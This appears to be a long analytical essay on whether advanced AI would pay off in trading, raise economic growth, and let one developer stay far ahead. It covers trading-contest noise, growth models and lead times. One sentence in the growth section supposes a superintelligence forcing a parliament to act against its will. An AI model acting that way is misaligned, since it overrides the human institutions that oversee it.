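| Wang's 2026 replay | 217 trading days | Simulated; 0.05% plus an allowance for moving the price | Model averages from −0.6% to +8.1% | S&P 500 fund: +12.1% |
| Barton's users' agents | Ten weeks, 2026 | Mostly simulated; about 0.055% per trade | 15% of accounts ahead in the final week | Human small traders: 53% ahead |

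These contests ranked the models differently. Alibaba's Qwen won the first Alpha Arena and came last in Rallies Arena. OpenAI's model did the reverse. Grok 4.20 was the best model in the Alpha Arena stock round, but *Prediction Arena* (2026) reports that a version of it lost a fifth of its money in eight weeks of betting on real events. The versions and markets differ, so the reversals don't prove that every result was luck. But anyone who had picked a model based on one contest could have lost heavily in the next.

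Other results are more favourable. *When Agents Trade* (2025) reports that agents in live markets often did better than buying and holding. However, one of its agent designs made 22 per cent on Tesla shares with one model and lost 39 per cent with another. According to ThinkAdvisor, an AI blogger who tracked 11 such contests found that at least one model made money in every contest, but the median model did so in only two.

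### Why short trials mislead

Much of the spread in the results of these contests is noise. In Wang's test, two runs of the same model that differed only in a random setting ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while the best and worst models of 2026 were only 8.7 points apart.

Wang also estimated each run's alpha, the return left after subtracting what anyone could have earned by holding the market and certain common types of share. With about a year of data, the standard error was 7.2 points a year, so an agent would need an alpha of roughly 14 points to stand out from chance. The error shrinks with the square root of time, so an agent with a real advantage of 5 points a year, an excellent record for a large fund, would need about eight years to demonstrate it.

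A contest adds another problem, because people mostly hear about the winner. If six traders have no skill and their luck is independent, the best of them will on average finish 1.27 standard errors above the group's average. With the same standard error of 7.2 points, that is about 9 points after a year. Trading with borrowed money can produce far larger gaps in seventeen days.

Researchers can get more data by replaying old markets, but a model may have memorised them. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual shares had moved in 2022, without showing it any data. It got the direction right 75 per cent of the time, while always guessing the more common direction would have scored 53 per cent. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2025) shows that impressive replay results can also be fragile. The makers of FinMem, a trading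 agent, had reported a 62 per cent gain on Tesla shares over six months. Li's team reran it over the same months with two other OpenAI models and got gains of 20 per cent and 5 per cent. When they extended their tests to two decades and more than a hundred companies, the advantages reported in earlier papers mostly faded.

The better-controlled trials agree more closely. None of Wang's 91 runs had a significant alpha, and the average was −2.3 points a year, with an uncertainty range that just reaches zero. Zhu and colleagues found that one model had roughly no skill at choosing shares and nine had negative skill, so even the 85 per cent return came largely from holding the kinds of share that happened to rise. Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan (2026), in *AI Managed Household Portfolios*, collected language models' daily share recommendations and also found no significant excess return.

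A very narrow system did better than the general models in Wang's test. A simple rule that follows price trends made 19 per cent in 2026 and 67 per cent in 2020, more than any model averaged in either period, though it lost 6 per cent in 2022. The rule had an advantage because the list of shares consisted of companies that are large today and so had risen for years. But the general models traded the same list and still made less.

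Wang mostly used cheap or mid-sized models, and Barton and colleagues mostly ran their agents on one Chinese model, so these trials don't rule out that the strongest models of late 2026 can trade profitably. They do show that a model can read financial news competently and write code, yet have no measurable skill at picking shares.

### Why skill may not become profit

Wang's agents bought the shares with the most favourable news, but they earned about as much when Wang removed the headlines or replaced them with another company's. The most likely reason is that other traders had already read the news. Wang tested a rule that buys after good company results and sells after bad ones. The rule appeared to gain 0.32 per cent per trade when the test wrongly let it trade at the closing price on headlines published later that evening. When it had to wait for the next morning's opening price, it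 lost 0.07 per cent.

ChatGPT seems to have real forecasting skill. According to ThinkAdvisor, it correctly predicted the direction of earnings estimates 68 per cent of the time in the last quarter of 2025. But a trader can profit from understanding public information well only if the price doesn't already reflect that information.

Some of what moves prices cannot be known in advance by anyone. Suppose that information available today, public or private, could explain at most 5 per cent of the variation in next week's returns, and that the rest comes from events nobody can foresee. The best possible forecast then has a correlation of *r* = √0.05, or 0.22, with the outcome. If returns follow a bell curve, it gets the direction right with probability

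1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/*π*,

which is 57 per cent. The 5 per cent is invented, and nobody knows the true figure. Whatever it is, it limits a superintelligence as well. Being right 57 per cent of the time across thousands of shares would still be worth a fortune, until the trader's own orders moved prices too far.

Trading profit is a poor measure of general ability because markets become harder to beat as other traders improve, whereas an open problem in physics doesn't get harder when other people get better at physics. If every trading firm used the same excellent model, they might all earn nothing from it.

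Successful bots could also be missing from the public trials. The investor Alexander Izydorczyk told ThinkAdvisor that no AI trading bot he tracks has shown a lasting advantage, but that outsiders won't hear about the first ones that do because their owners will keep quiet. And picking shares from a prompt may be the wrong job for a general model. Mannix (2026), in *New LLMs are proving to be surprisingly good quants*, reports that the models' progress in mathematics means they can plausibly help with financial research. A general model that wrote better narrow trading programs than the existing ones would have beaten the specialists without placing an order itself.

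### High-Flyer and DeepSeek

The Chinese fund High-Flyer has backed both trading software and general models, so the two can be compared under the same owner. It trades shares by computer from Hangzhou, and at its peak in 2021 it managed more than 100 billion yuan, or about $15 billion. It bought about 10,000 of Nvidia's advanced chips before the United States restricted their export. In 2023 its co-founder Liang Wenfeng used the fund's money to set up DeepSeek to build general models.

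A 50 per cent return on the whole fund at its peak would have been about $7.5 billion in a year, much of it at the expense of other investors. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that came close to OpenAI's best public one. DeepSeek had estimated that the final training run for R1's underlying model cost less than $6 million in computing. Investors who had expected AI developers to need ever more chips sold shares on 27 January, and Nvidia lost about $590 billion of its market value, the largest one-day loss for any American company until then. That is nearly eighty times the fund's hypothetical profit for a very good year.

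The two sums measure different things. A fall in market value reflects a change in investors' expectations, which a false rumour can also cause. Nvidia produced no fewer chips that day, and its shares recovered more than two fifths of the loss the next day. The comparison is good evidence that a general model can move markets without trading in them, but little evidence of how much R1 changed the economy.

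DeepSeek is also a single case, and people know about it only because it succeeded. Many other trading firms have skilled programmers and fast computers but have not produced a leading general model. High-Flyer supplied DeepSeek with money, chips and experienced staff. Its trading programs did not gradually turn into R1, so the case does not support the suggestion, in the 2020 exchange about trading firms, that software trained on profit might grow into transformative AI.

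DeepSeek's origins did not make its models unusually good traders either. One of them gained 5 per cent in the first Alpha Arena. DeepSeek also made about 5 per cent in Rallies Arena, less than half of what the S&P 500 returned. It was among the models with the larger losses in six weeks of live currency trading for HKU Business School's *Who Is the Best AI FX Trader?*

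## How much extra output more intelligence would buy

Trading is such a small part of the economy that a general model could fail at it and still change output enormously. The size of the change would depend on how much other work the model could do, and on how much the work it couldn't do slowed production. Some computer scientists and economists expect this remaining work to limit even very capable AI to a modest total effect, or to delay its effect by many decades.

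### AI as normal technology

The best-known statement of this view is *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so a normal technology can still have large effects. They object to treating AI as something like a separate species that is highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent.

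*AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan's slides for a talk at the World Bank, uses programming to illustrate the steps between a new ability and its effect on society. Researchers invent a method (the language model), companies build a product on it (a code editor), and some individuals learn to make simple apps with the product. People and organisations rearrange their work around it only later. A better model helps with the first step but does not by itself change, for example, a hospital's liability rules.

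In September 2025 the pair's newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, gave examples of how slow the later steps can be. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1 per cent of users used them on any given day. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11 per cent in 2023 to 12 per cent in 2024. Air traffic control still uses mid-20th-century technology, although the drawbacks of not replacing it are plain. Faster work may also add nothing of value. If lawyers on both sides of a case can write twice as many filings, neither side gains, much as trading firms gain nothing once all of them have paid for speed.

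The usage figures are old by AI standards, but Narayanan and Kapoor would not expect newer models to change them much. They predict slow effects even if AI's abilities keep advancing rapidly, and say a breakthrough tomorrow should not make anyone more sceptical of their view. They also doubt that self-improving AI would lead to superintelligence, because the obstacles lie outside the system and no change to its design would remove them. They concede in a footnote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI does learn to improve itself.

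Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe advanced AI as transformative and call for dramatic changes to institutions. They still expect the speed of human and organisational change to determine how quickly AI changes society. Their view is closer to Hanson's than the word "normal" suggests. Electricity changed society far more than trading programs have, so they disagree with him mostly about how long the total effect would take.

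### Acemoglu's multiplication

The economist Daron Acemoglu estimates a much smaller gain in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He expects AI to raise total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and equipment combined, by no more than 0.66 per cent over ten years.

He relies on Hulten's theorem, which holds for small changes. If a sector accounts for a share *s* of the economy and its productivity rises by a small percentage *p*, total output rises by about *s* × *p*. For example, if a sector that makes up 2 per cent of the economy becomes 10 per cent more productive, total output rises by about 0.2 per cent. The improvement frees labour and materials worth 0.2 per cent of output, which people can use to produce something else of about the same value.

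Acemoglu applies this to tasks. According to *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critical essay, he starts from estimates that AI could affect about 20 per cent of tasks and that 23 per cent of those would be profitable to automate. Multiplying the two gives 4.6 per cent of the economy, and an average cost saving of about 14 per cent on those tasks gives his 0.66 per cent. Output would grow somewhat more because firms would also invest more. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* gives his range as 1.1 to 1.6 per cent over the decade. American output has grown by about 3 per cent a year since 1947, so ten years of AI would add the equivalent of four to six months of ordinary growth.

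Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used Acemoglu's method with some different inputs and got a gain of 0.7 percentage points a year, about ten times his. The inputs are also out of date. The estimates of which tasks AI could do are from 2023 and 2024, and agents have since become far better at paid freelance work. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* also objects that Acemoglu claims to cover all of AI's effects on the economy but sets the most important ones aside.

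The main problem with applying the theorem to a superintelligence is that Acemoglu's multiplication holds the share fixed. That is reasonable when a task gets 14 per cent cheaper, but not when it becomes almost free.

### From one per cent of the economy to nearly all of it

To handle large changes, economists need to know how easily one kind of work can replace another. They express this as the elasticity of substitution, *σ*. When *σ* is below one, scarce tasks hold back the whole. Suppose that output *Y* comes from two groups of tasks, *X*, which AI will take over, and *Z*, which it won't:

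*Y*^(*σ*−1)/*σ*^ = *aX*^(*σ*−1)/*σ*^ + *bZ*^(*σ*−1)/*σ*^,

where *a* and *b* are constants. Now let AI supply *X* without limit while *Z* stays as it was. With *σ* below one, the exponent is negative, so the *X* term shrinks to zero and only the *Z* term remains. In a competitive market, the *Z* term's part of the original total equals the share of spending that went to those tasks, which is 1 − *s*. Output therefore rises by the factor

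(1 − *s*)^−*σ*/(1−*σ*)^.

At *σ* = 0.5 this is simply 1/(1 − *s*). The table gives the rise in output for other values too.

| Share *s* that becomes unlimited | *σ* = 0.3 | *σ* = 0.5 | *σ* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | +0.4% | +1% | +3% |
| One third | +19% | +50% | 3.4 times |
| Half | +35% | 2 times | 8 times |
| 95 per cent | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |
| 99 per cent | 7 times | 100 times | 1,000,000 times |

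Banks and other trading firms took in about $375 billion from trading in 2025, or a third of one per cent of world output. If software did all of that work with unlimited speed and skill, output would rise by about a third of one per cent, according to the formula with *σ* at 0.5. On the same assumptions, a system able to do 95 per cent of the economy's work would multiply output by twenty.

Automating the last tasks adds the most output. At *σ* = 0.5, automating the first half of the economy adds output equal to that of the original economy, while going from 95 to 99 per cent automation adds 80 times that amount.

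The formula comes from *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, by the Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026), who apply it to software and to mental work in general. Software is about 2 per cent of American output, so making it unlimited would raise output by about 2 per cent at *σ* = 0.5. Work that a person could do remotely on a computer earns perhaps a third of national income, and making all of it unlimited would raise output by just under a fifth at Jones and Tonetti's preferred *σ* of 0.3.

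If *σ* were one or more, making even a single task unlimited would make output infinite. History suggests *σ* is below one. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Jones's remark that an ordinary desk now holds roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, though nobody is 100 million times as productive. That rules out very easy substitution, but *σ* could still be 0.3 or 0.75. Published estimates for the American economy run from 0.45 to 0.87, but they measure how easily equipment replaces labour, not how easily one task replaces another. Nobody has measured the elasticity between the work a superintelligence could do and the work it could not.

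### When workers change jobs

The formula assumes that a translator who loses her job to software produces nothing afterwards. In reality she would probably find other work, and the tasks still waiting for people would get more hands. If all the freed labour and equipment could move to those tasks, each would receive 1/(1 − *s*) times as much, and output would rise by the larger factor

(1 − *s*)^−1/(1−*σ*)^.

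Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, assume that workers and equipment move to the tasks that haven't been automated. If *σ* is 0.5 and a tenth of tasks are left to people, output rises 100-fold, compared with tenfold if nobody moves. If *σ* is 0.3 and a third of the economy is automated, output rises by about 79 per cent, compared with 19 per cent. The larger figures are too high for the short run, since a bond trader can't become an electrician in a week and much of the old equipment would be useless in its new job. The smaller figures are too low for periods longer than a few years.

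The claim that output could grow "without limit" is also exaggerated. If AI added only nine times the existing labour and equipment to each task, output could rise at most tenfold, even if every task were automated. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that all the world's computers could run perhaps 100 million simulated workers, fewer than the American labour force.

Both formulas leave out new products and faster research. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, compare the light bulb with the microscope. The light bulb raised output per hour permanently, but growth went back to normal once everybody had one. The microscope affected growth for longer because it helped people make further discoveries. AI that does research would resemble the microscope, and a calculation based on AI taking over today's tasks leaves out that part of its value.

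### Weak links

Many economists call a bottleneck a weak link. The standard example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 because a rubber seal failed, even though nearly everything else worked.

Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones built the idea into a 2019 model of AI and growth, in which machines take over more and more tasks, but the tasks people still do are essential and improve slowly. As everything else gets cheaper, those tasks absorb a growing share of spending. This is the Baumol effect, which explains why a haircut costs more in a rich country although barbers there cut no faster. So growth can stay ordinary even when automation is nearly complete. But the model also allows explosive growth if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas.

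Jones and Tonetti estimated how much past growth came from automation. They asked ChatGPT's research tool to list essential tasks in several American industries and to say which of them machines did in each period. They conclude that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. They also estimate that if firms had automated nothing new after 1950, American productivity growth up to 2023 would have been 87 per cent lower, even if machines had kept getting better at the tasks they already did.

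They then ran the model forward, with automation and research each speeding up the other. In the first simulation, machines keep improving as they have in American business generally. Growth rises from 2 per cent a year to only 2.5 per cent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 per cent above their old trend. In the second, the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has. Growth starts at 4.2 per cent, nears 10 per cent by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Their examples of work that people may keep for decades include looking after a patient with dementia through a confused night.

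A single number, *Φ*, explains most of the difference. It measures how strongly growth feeds back on itself, and is roughly

*Φ* = (0.5 + 1.43*x*)/3.

Here *x* is the percentage by which the share of tasks done by people shrinks each year, 0.5 is the yearly improvement in people's own work and 3 is the economy's initial growth rate. The coefficient 1.43 is 1/(1 − *σ*) for *σ* = 0.3. Growth eventually settles at a steady rate if *Φ* is below one and accelerates without limit if it is above one. *Φ* reaches one when *x* is about 1.75. The computer simulation has an *x* of 4, well above that threshold, and even the more cautious business simulation, with an *x* of 1.7, is only just below it.

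A *Φ* only slightly above 1 would hardly matter to anyone now alive. In a simplified version of the model, output becomes infinite after 1/((*Φ* − 1)*g*) years, where *g* is the initial growth rate. With a *Φ* of 1.1 and growth of 2 per cent, that takes 500 years. With the computer industry's values, it takes 23 years in the simplified version and about 40 in the full simulation. The effect in this century depends on whether *x* is nearer to 2 or to 4.

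*x* is also the least reliable input. Jones and Tonetti call their way of measuring it "heroic". They report that if the true pace of automation was only half of ChatGPT's estimate, the advantage of machines over people in American business falls from at least 3.6 percentage points a year to at least 0.1.

The model may be too slow for a different reason. Both simulations base their pace on decades when people designed the machines, the kind of extrapolation Yudkowsky objected to in 2008. As of July 2026, Jones's fastest scenario had growth reaching 13 per cent by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). The blogger expects at least 30 per cent by then, mainly because they think automation will come sooner than Jones is willing to imagine. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the gap between economists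 and AI companies largely to how seriously each side takes weak links.

Weak links limit harm less than they limit output. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that someone who damages one link can break the chain, so a model that is superhuman only at programming could help a criminal attack the financial system long before AI makes anyone much richer. Kapoor and Narayanan similarly conceded in their newsletter in May 2026 that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt a technology. AI could therefore have a large and early effect on society even if output rises slowly.

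### The case for explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu, of Epoch AI, call growth explosive if a year's world output is at least 30 per cent above the previous peak. They examine three arguments for expecting such growth and nine against.

Their main argument starts from the observation that a rich society can use its output to build more factories and power stations, but not to produce more adult workers. AI that could replace workers would remove this limit, because firms could spend their profits on more of it. Some of the extra output would also fund research, which makes every worker and factory more productive. They use estimates in which doubling research effort eventually raises the level of technology by about a quarter, close to the figure behind MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast. Growth would then accelerate even if doubling all physical inputs raised output by only about 60 per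 cent.

The weak point is the phrase "all physical inputs", because these include energy and land, and nobody can double the land. But Erdil and Besiroglu find that output could grow a great deal before either one limited it. Sunlight reaching Earth carries about a thousand times the energy people use, and towns cover only about 1.5 per cent of habitable land.

A second argument requires no new technology, only cheap digital workers. In their model, growth passes 30 per cent a year if the economy saves a fifth of its output and the computing hardware and electricity for one AI worker cost less than about $15,000. They estimated the actual cost at about $15,000 too, based on 2023 prices and a guess at how much computation a human brain performs. That estimate left no margin and excluded the cost of a robot body, at a time when an industrial welding robot cost around $100,000. Computing gets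 cheaper quickly, so the argument is stronger now than when they wrote it, but for physical work it also depends on the price of robots, which is much harder to predict.

The third argument allows for weak links that never go away. In a deliberately pessimistic case, people keep a quarter of all tasks and *σ* is only a third. Output still rises eightfold once the freed workers have moved to the tasks people keep. Growth would average over 30 per cent a year if that took less than eight years, and a little over 5 per cent, which would be remarkable but not explosive, if it took forty.

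So the answer depends on the speed of the change, for which Erdil and Besiroglu have less evidence. They note that China sustained growth of about 10 per cent a year and briefly reached 15, and suggest that 30 per cent is not far-fetched in an economy where AI helps with the building. That seems optimistic, because China was mostly building kinds of factory and railway that other countries had already developed.

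On regulation, they point out that England banned the export of textile machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, and that smugglers got around the bans between the 1780s and the 1840s. Air traffic control is a good counterexample. The English case shows that a country can't keep a valuable technology to itself forever, which is somewhat reassuring for anyone worried about concentration. But the smuggling went on for sixty years, so the case doesn't show that adoption is fast.

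Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth this century at about even if AI arrives that can do most or all of the work people do. They consider any estimate below 20 per cent unreasonably low. Growth in Jones and Tonetti's weak-link model also explodes once machines can do everything, so the two views conflict less than they appear to. The two pairs disagree about *σ* and about how long the last tasks will take to automate.

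It is harder to model whether a superintelligence would shorten that time. Erdil and Besiroglu suspect that the bottlenecks are linked, so that if great intelligence can get round one, it can probably get round the others. Narayanan and Kapoor think the important bottlenecks are laws, habits and organisations, which a cleverer design can't remove. A superintelligence could invent a robot nurse or a drug that needs a shorter trial, but it could not make a parliament pass a law in an afternoon unless it acted against the parliament's will. If it did that, the slowness of institutions would no longer protect anybody.

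### The American economy in late 2026

So far the national figures look ordinary. American unemployment was 4.0 per cent in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). In May, Kapoor and Narayanan cited the journalist Derek Thompson, who had observed that growth was average and that employment and wages were rising even in jobs that seemed easy to automate. Thompson thought a normal technology would produce this pattern.

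The explosive models would also produce this result at this stage. Take the simple formula with *σ* at 0.5, and suppose that ten percentage points of the economy's work become unlimited every decade. In the first decade, output rises by 11 per cent, or about 1 per cent a year on top of normal growth. In the decade when the share left to people falls from 11 per cent to 1 per cent, the same pace of automation raises output elevenfold, or 27 per cent a year.

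If AI were already making one per cent of the economy's work nearly free each year, average growth should show an extra percentage point. It doesn't, so either AI is taking over less work than that, or the savings are much smaller. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* warns that lasting effects would in any case take years to appear in statistics on jobs or productivity, as they did with earlier technologies.

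Unemployment is a worse guide to the pace of automation than growth is. In a weak-link economy, human labour remains the scarce input until automation is nearly complete, so people who lose one job are needed in another. Unemployment can therefore be low when automation is slow, and also when it is fast but not yet nearly complete.

Forecasters expect moderate economic change from AI. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and members of the public. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 and American growth of 2.5 per cent a year, compared with about 2 per cent in standard forecasts. When asked to imagine rapid progress, with AI surpassing people at many mental and physical tasks, the experts expected growth of around 4 per cent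 and a fall in the share of adults in the labour force from 62 to 55 per cent by 2050. AI would account for about half of that fall, or ten million jobs.

The experts disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how soon it would arrive. More news about what AI can do is therefore unlikely to settle their disagreement.

In some surveys, forecasters still expect very broad AI ability to be decades away. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked when AI would beat the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster, a person with an excellent forecasting record, said 2047. The panel answered in April and May 2026, before an Anthropic model more than doubled its predecessor's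 score on freelance projects. Because the question covers every such occupation, the answers also depend on the last ones AI would master, so they could be late even if AI masters most occupations soon.

### Observations that would separate the views

One way to test the value of *σ* is to track spending on a kind of work, such as translation, after AI makes it cheap. If *σ* is well below one, people will buy more translation but spend a smaller share of their income on it. If the share rises instead, substitution is easier than Jones and Tonetti assume, and the gains from the next tasks will be larger than their model predicts. The test only works for a fixed group of tasks, because total spending on AI can also rise when AI spreads to new ones.

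Another piece of evidence is who does the work of adopting AI. In 2025 OpenAI was sending engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere, and to farmers, to fit its models into their work. If agents learn to do that job, better AI will speed up its own spread, which Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect. New companies would also provide evidence. A firm that starts with AI and few employees has no old habits to change, so if organisational change is the main obstacle, such firms should quickly take customers from established ones. If they don't, the main obstacle is probably regulation, physical work or the AI itself.

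Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI will never do much better than trained teams of people at forecasting elections and other political events, because good human forecasters already come close to the lowest error possible. A large and lasting lead for AI over the best human teams would count against this prediction. Forecasts of share prices seem to have a similar limit. If politics, medicine and engineering have it too, a superintelligence would often know little more than an expert, and extra intelligence would add less output than the growth models assume.

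The clearest evidence would come from comparing growth with what machines can do. Several years of American growth above 5 per cent would be very hard to reconcile with the slower of Jones and Tonetti's simulations. Growth of 2 per cent would be weak evidence while people still do most of the nursing, building and repair. Erdil and Besiroglu's models would be wrong if growth stayed at 2 per cent for a decade even though robots could do those jobs too, for less than a worker's wage and without legal obstacles.

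## How long a leading system would stay ahead

Even if AI makes the economy grow explosively, the first mover need not end up with a large share of it. That share depends partly on its lead, which people usually give in months. How much a lead of a few months matters depends on the speed of progress. When the Jane Street audience asked about speed in 2011, Hanson replied that a year is slow in an economy that doubles every month. In a farming society, where he estimated that output took 909 years to double, a village three months ahead of its neighbours would have been about 0.02 per cent richer.

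### From months to shares

Suppose that a rival follows the same path as the leader *L* months later, and that capability doubles every *D* months. The leader is then ahead by a factor of

*f* = 2^*L*/*D*^.

Suppose also that the leading project would hold 5 per cent of the world's capability if nobody were ahead. Its share becomes 0.05*f*/(0.05*f* + 0.95).

| Capability doubles every | Three-month lead | Share of world capability | Six-month lead | Share of world capability |
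|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.19 times | 6% | 1.41 times | 7% |
| 3 months | 2 times | 10% | 4 times | 17% |
| 1 month | 8 times | 30% | 64 times | 77% |

This project would have to be 19 times ahead, or four and a quarter doublings, to hold half of the world's capability. A three-month lead would be enough only if capability doubled every three weeks.

The calculation assumes that everyone else is exactly *L* months behind, that *D* stays constant, and that leaked ideas don't help anyone catch up. It also adds up capability across projects, so twenty equal projects have twenty times as much as one. Yudkowsky would object that four chimpanzees don't add up to a person. If the same is true of AI, the table understates the leader's position.

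A system that was twice as capable as its rivals wouldn't necessarily win twice as many customers. In a 2011 debate, transcribed in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky described Carl Shulman's argument that if one company's emulated workers ran 10 per cent faster than anyone else's, every customer would buy from that company. But Yudkowsky then cited a study which found that productivity varies fivefold between factories, and that the less efficient ones still take ten years to go out of business. Hanson said that even being twice as good at one thing is often not a big advantage. Yudkowsky agreed that this was true in real markets, but "only because the market is inefficient".

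### How far behind the followers are

Open-weight models are the easiest followers to measure, because anyone can test them. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated that on 3 December the best of them, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) found that the gap in cybersecurity was roughly twice as long. Epoch AI also estimated an average lag of four months since January 2026 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score; its earlier estimate was three months.

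Estimates of how far open models trail the leading ones depend on the tests used. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. The private results are probably the better guide, because developers can train for a public test, deliberately or not. The gap also changes quickly. *How far behind is open-source AI?* shows that it shrank from nearly ten months in December 2024 to between two and three and a half months by mid-2026.

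Converting these lags into factors requires a doubling time. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. According to *METR Time Horizons*, that length doubled about every three and a half months for recent models, compared with every seven months in METR's original estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with different assumptions about the human times, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10 per cent.

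At that pace, a model with a three-month lead can finish tasks 1.8 times as long as its rivals can, and one with a lead of six and a half months can finish tasks 3.6 times as long. If its capability rose by the same factor, the project with 5 per cent of the world's capability would have 9 per cent with the shorter lead and 16 per cent with the longer one. The conversion is rough, because a model that can finish tasks 1.8 times as long is not necessarily 1.8 times as productive.

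### Rivals who arrive together

The leading companies seem to be closer to one another than to the open-weight developers. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P ≠ NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s (Aaronson, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, 2026). On 5 December the two companies announced that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (*Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, 2026). If two developers are a week apart and capability doubles every three and a half months, the leader is about 5 per cent more capable.

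The two companies may have been further apart than the dates suggest. A company that sees a rival publish has a strong reason to release its own result the same day, even if it has had the result for weeks, so a joint announcement doesn't show who was first. People also notice ties more than results that only one company has. Still, no one had solved the VP ≠ VNP problem in more than forty years, and it would be a remarkable coincidence for two companies to solve it so close together if one of them were years ahead.

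The lead has also changed hands, even after one company had progressed faster for about a year. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a collection of blog posts, compares each company's best models over time. In 2024, OpenAI introduced models that reason at length before they answer. Its models began to improve about twice as fast as before, and it overtook its competitors. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor in late 2025, and Anthropic took the lead.

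### What could lengthen a lead

Comparisons of public models leave out those that companies keep internal. OpenAI has an internal model that is ahead of even GPT-6.2 in the first stage of training, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). If a company holds a model back for three months, a rival that is three months behind its public model is six months behind its internal one. Meanwhile, only the company can use the better model for its research.

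Companies also guard their methods. METR staff spent eleven weeks in 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic and OpenAI are also withholding the methods behind their cryptographic findings, although publishing those methods could help attackers as well as competitors. But even these companies don't keep everything secret. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's training record in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, while acknowledging that this shows competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands.

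Followers may also struggle to pay for the computing power. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) points out that revenue brings more investment, and that closed developers may be able to train their models directly on users' feedback. A developer whose users download the model and run it themselves gets much less of that feedback.

The experiments behind a leading system may cost more than its final training run. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in what models can do. He reports that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26^ operations, and that outsiders have usually overestimated the amount. This should help followers, since ideas spread more easily than chips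 do. But he also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A follower that can afford to train the finished model may not be able to afford all the experiments that showed how to design it.

Some of the gains from better algorithms and data are available to everyone. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), Patel and Han trained small models on public data with published methods from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data cut the computation needed for a given performance by a factor of 12, and better model design cut it by a factor of 3.7. Together, these public improvements cut it by a factor of 44. However, their models used about a ten-millionth of the computation Kaplan mentions, so the results may differ at full size.

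### Measuring the speed-up

AI that helps with AI research lengthens a lead only if it helps the leader more than the followers. Suppose the leader progresses *u* times as fast as the next company. Its lead, measured by how long the follower needs to reach the same level, then grows by *u* − 1 months each month. If *u* is 1.9, a three-month lead grows to almost fourteen months within a year. If the follower speeds up by the same factor three months after the leader, the lead returns to three months. This is a larger gap in capability than before, because capability now doubles in less time.

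In 2011, an audience member asked Hanson why emulated brains running at twenty times human speed wouldn't produce a local explosion. Hanson answered that if no team could run its emulations much more cheaply than the others, the whole economy would grow faster and no group would gain a local advantage.

METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it used to on tasks with clear answers. The central estimate is 1.9 times, comparing the year after October 2025 with the year and a half before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration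 to AI.

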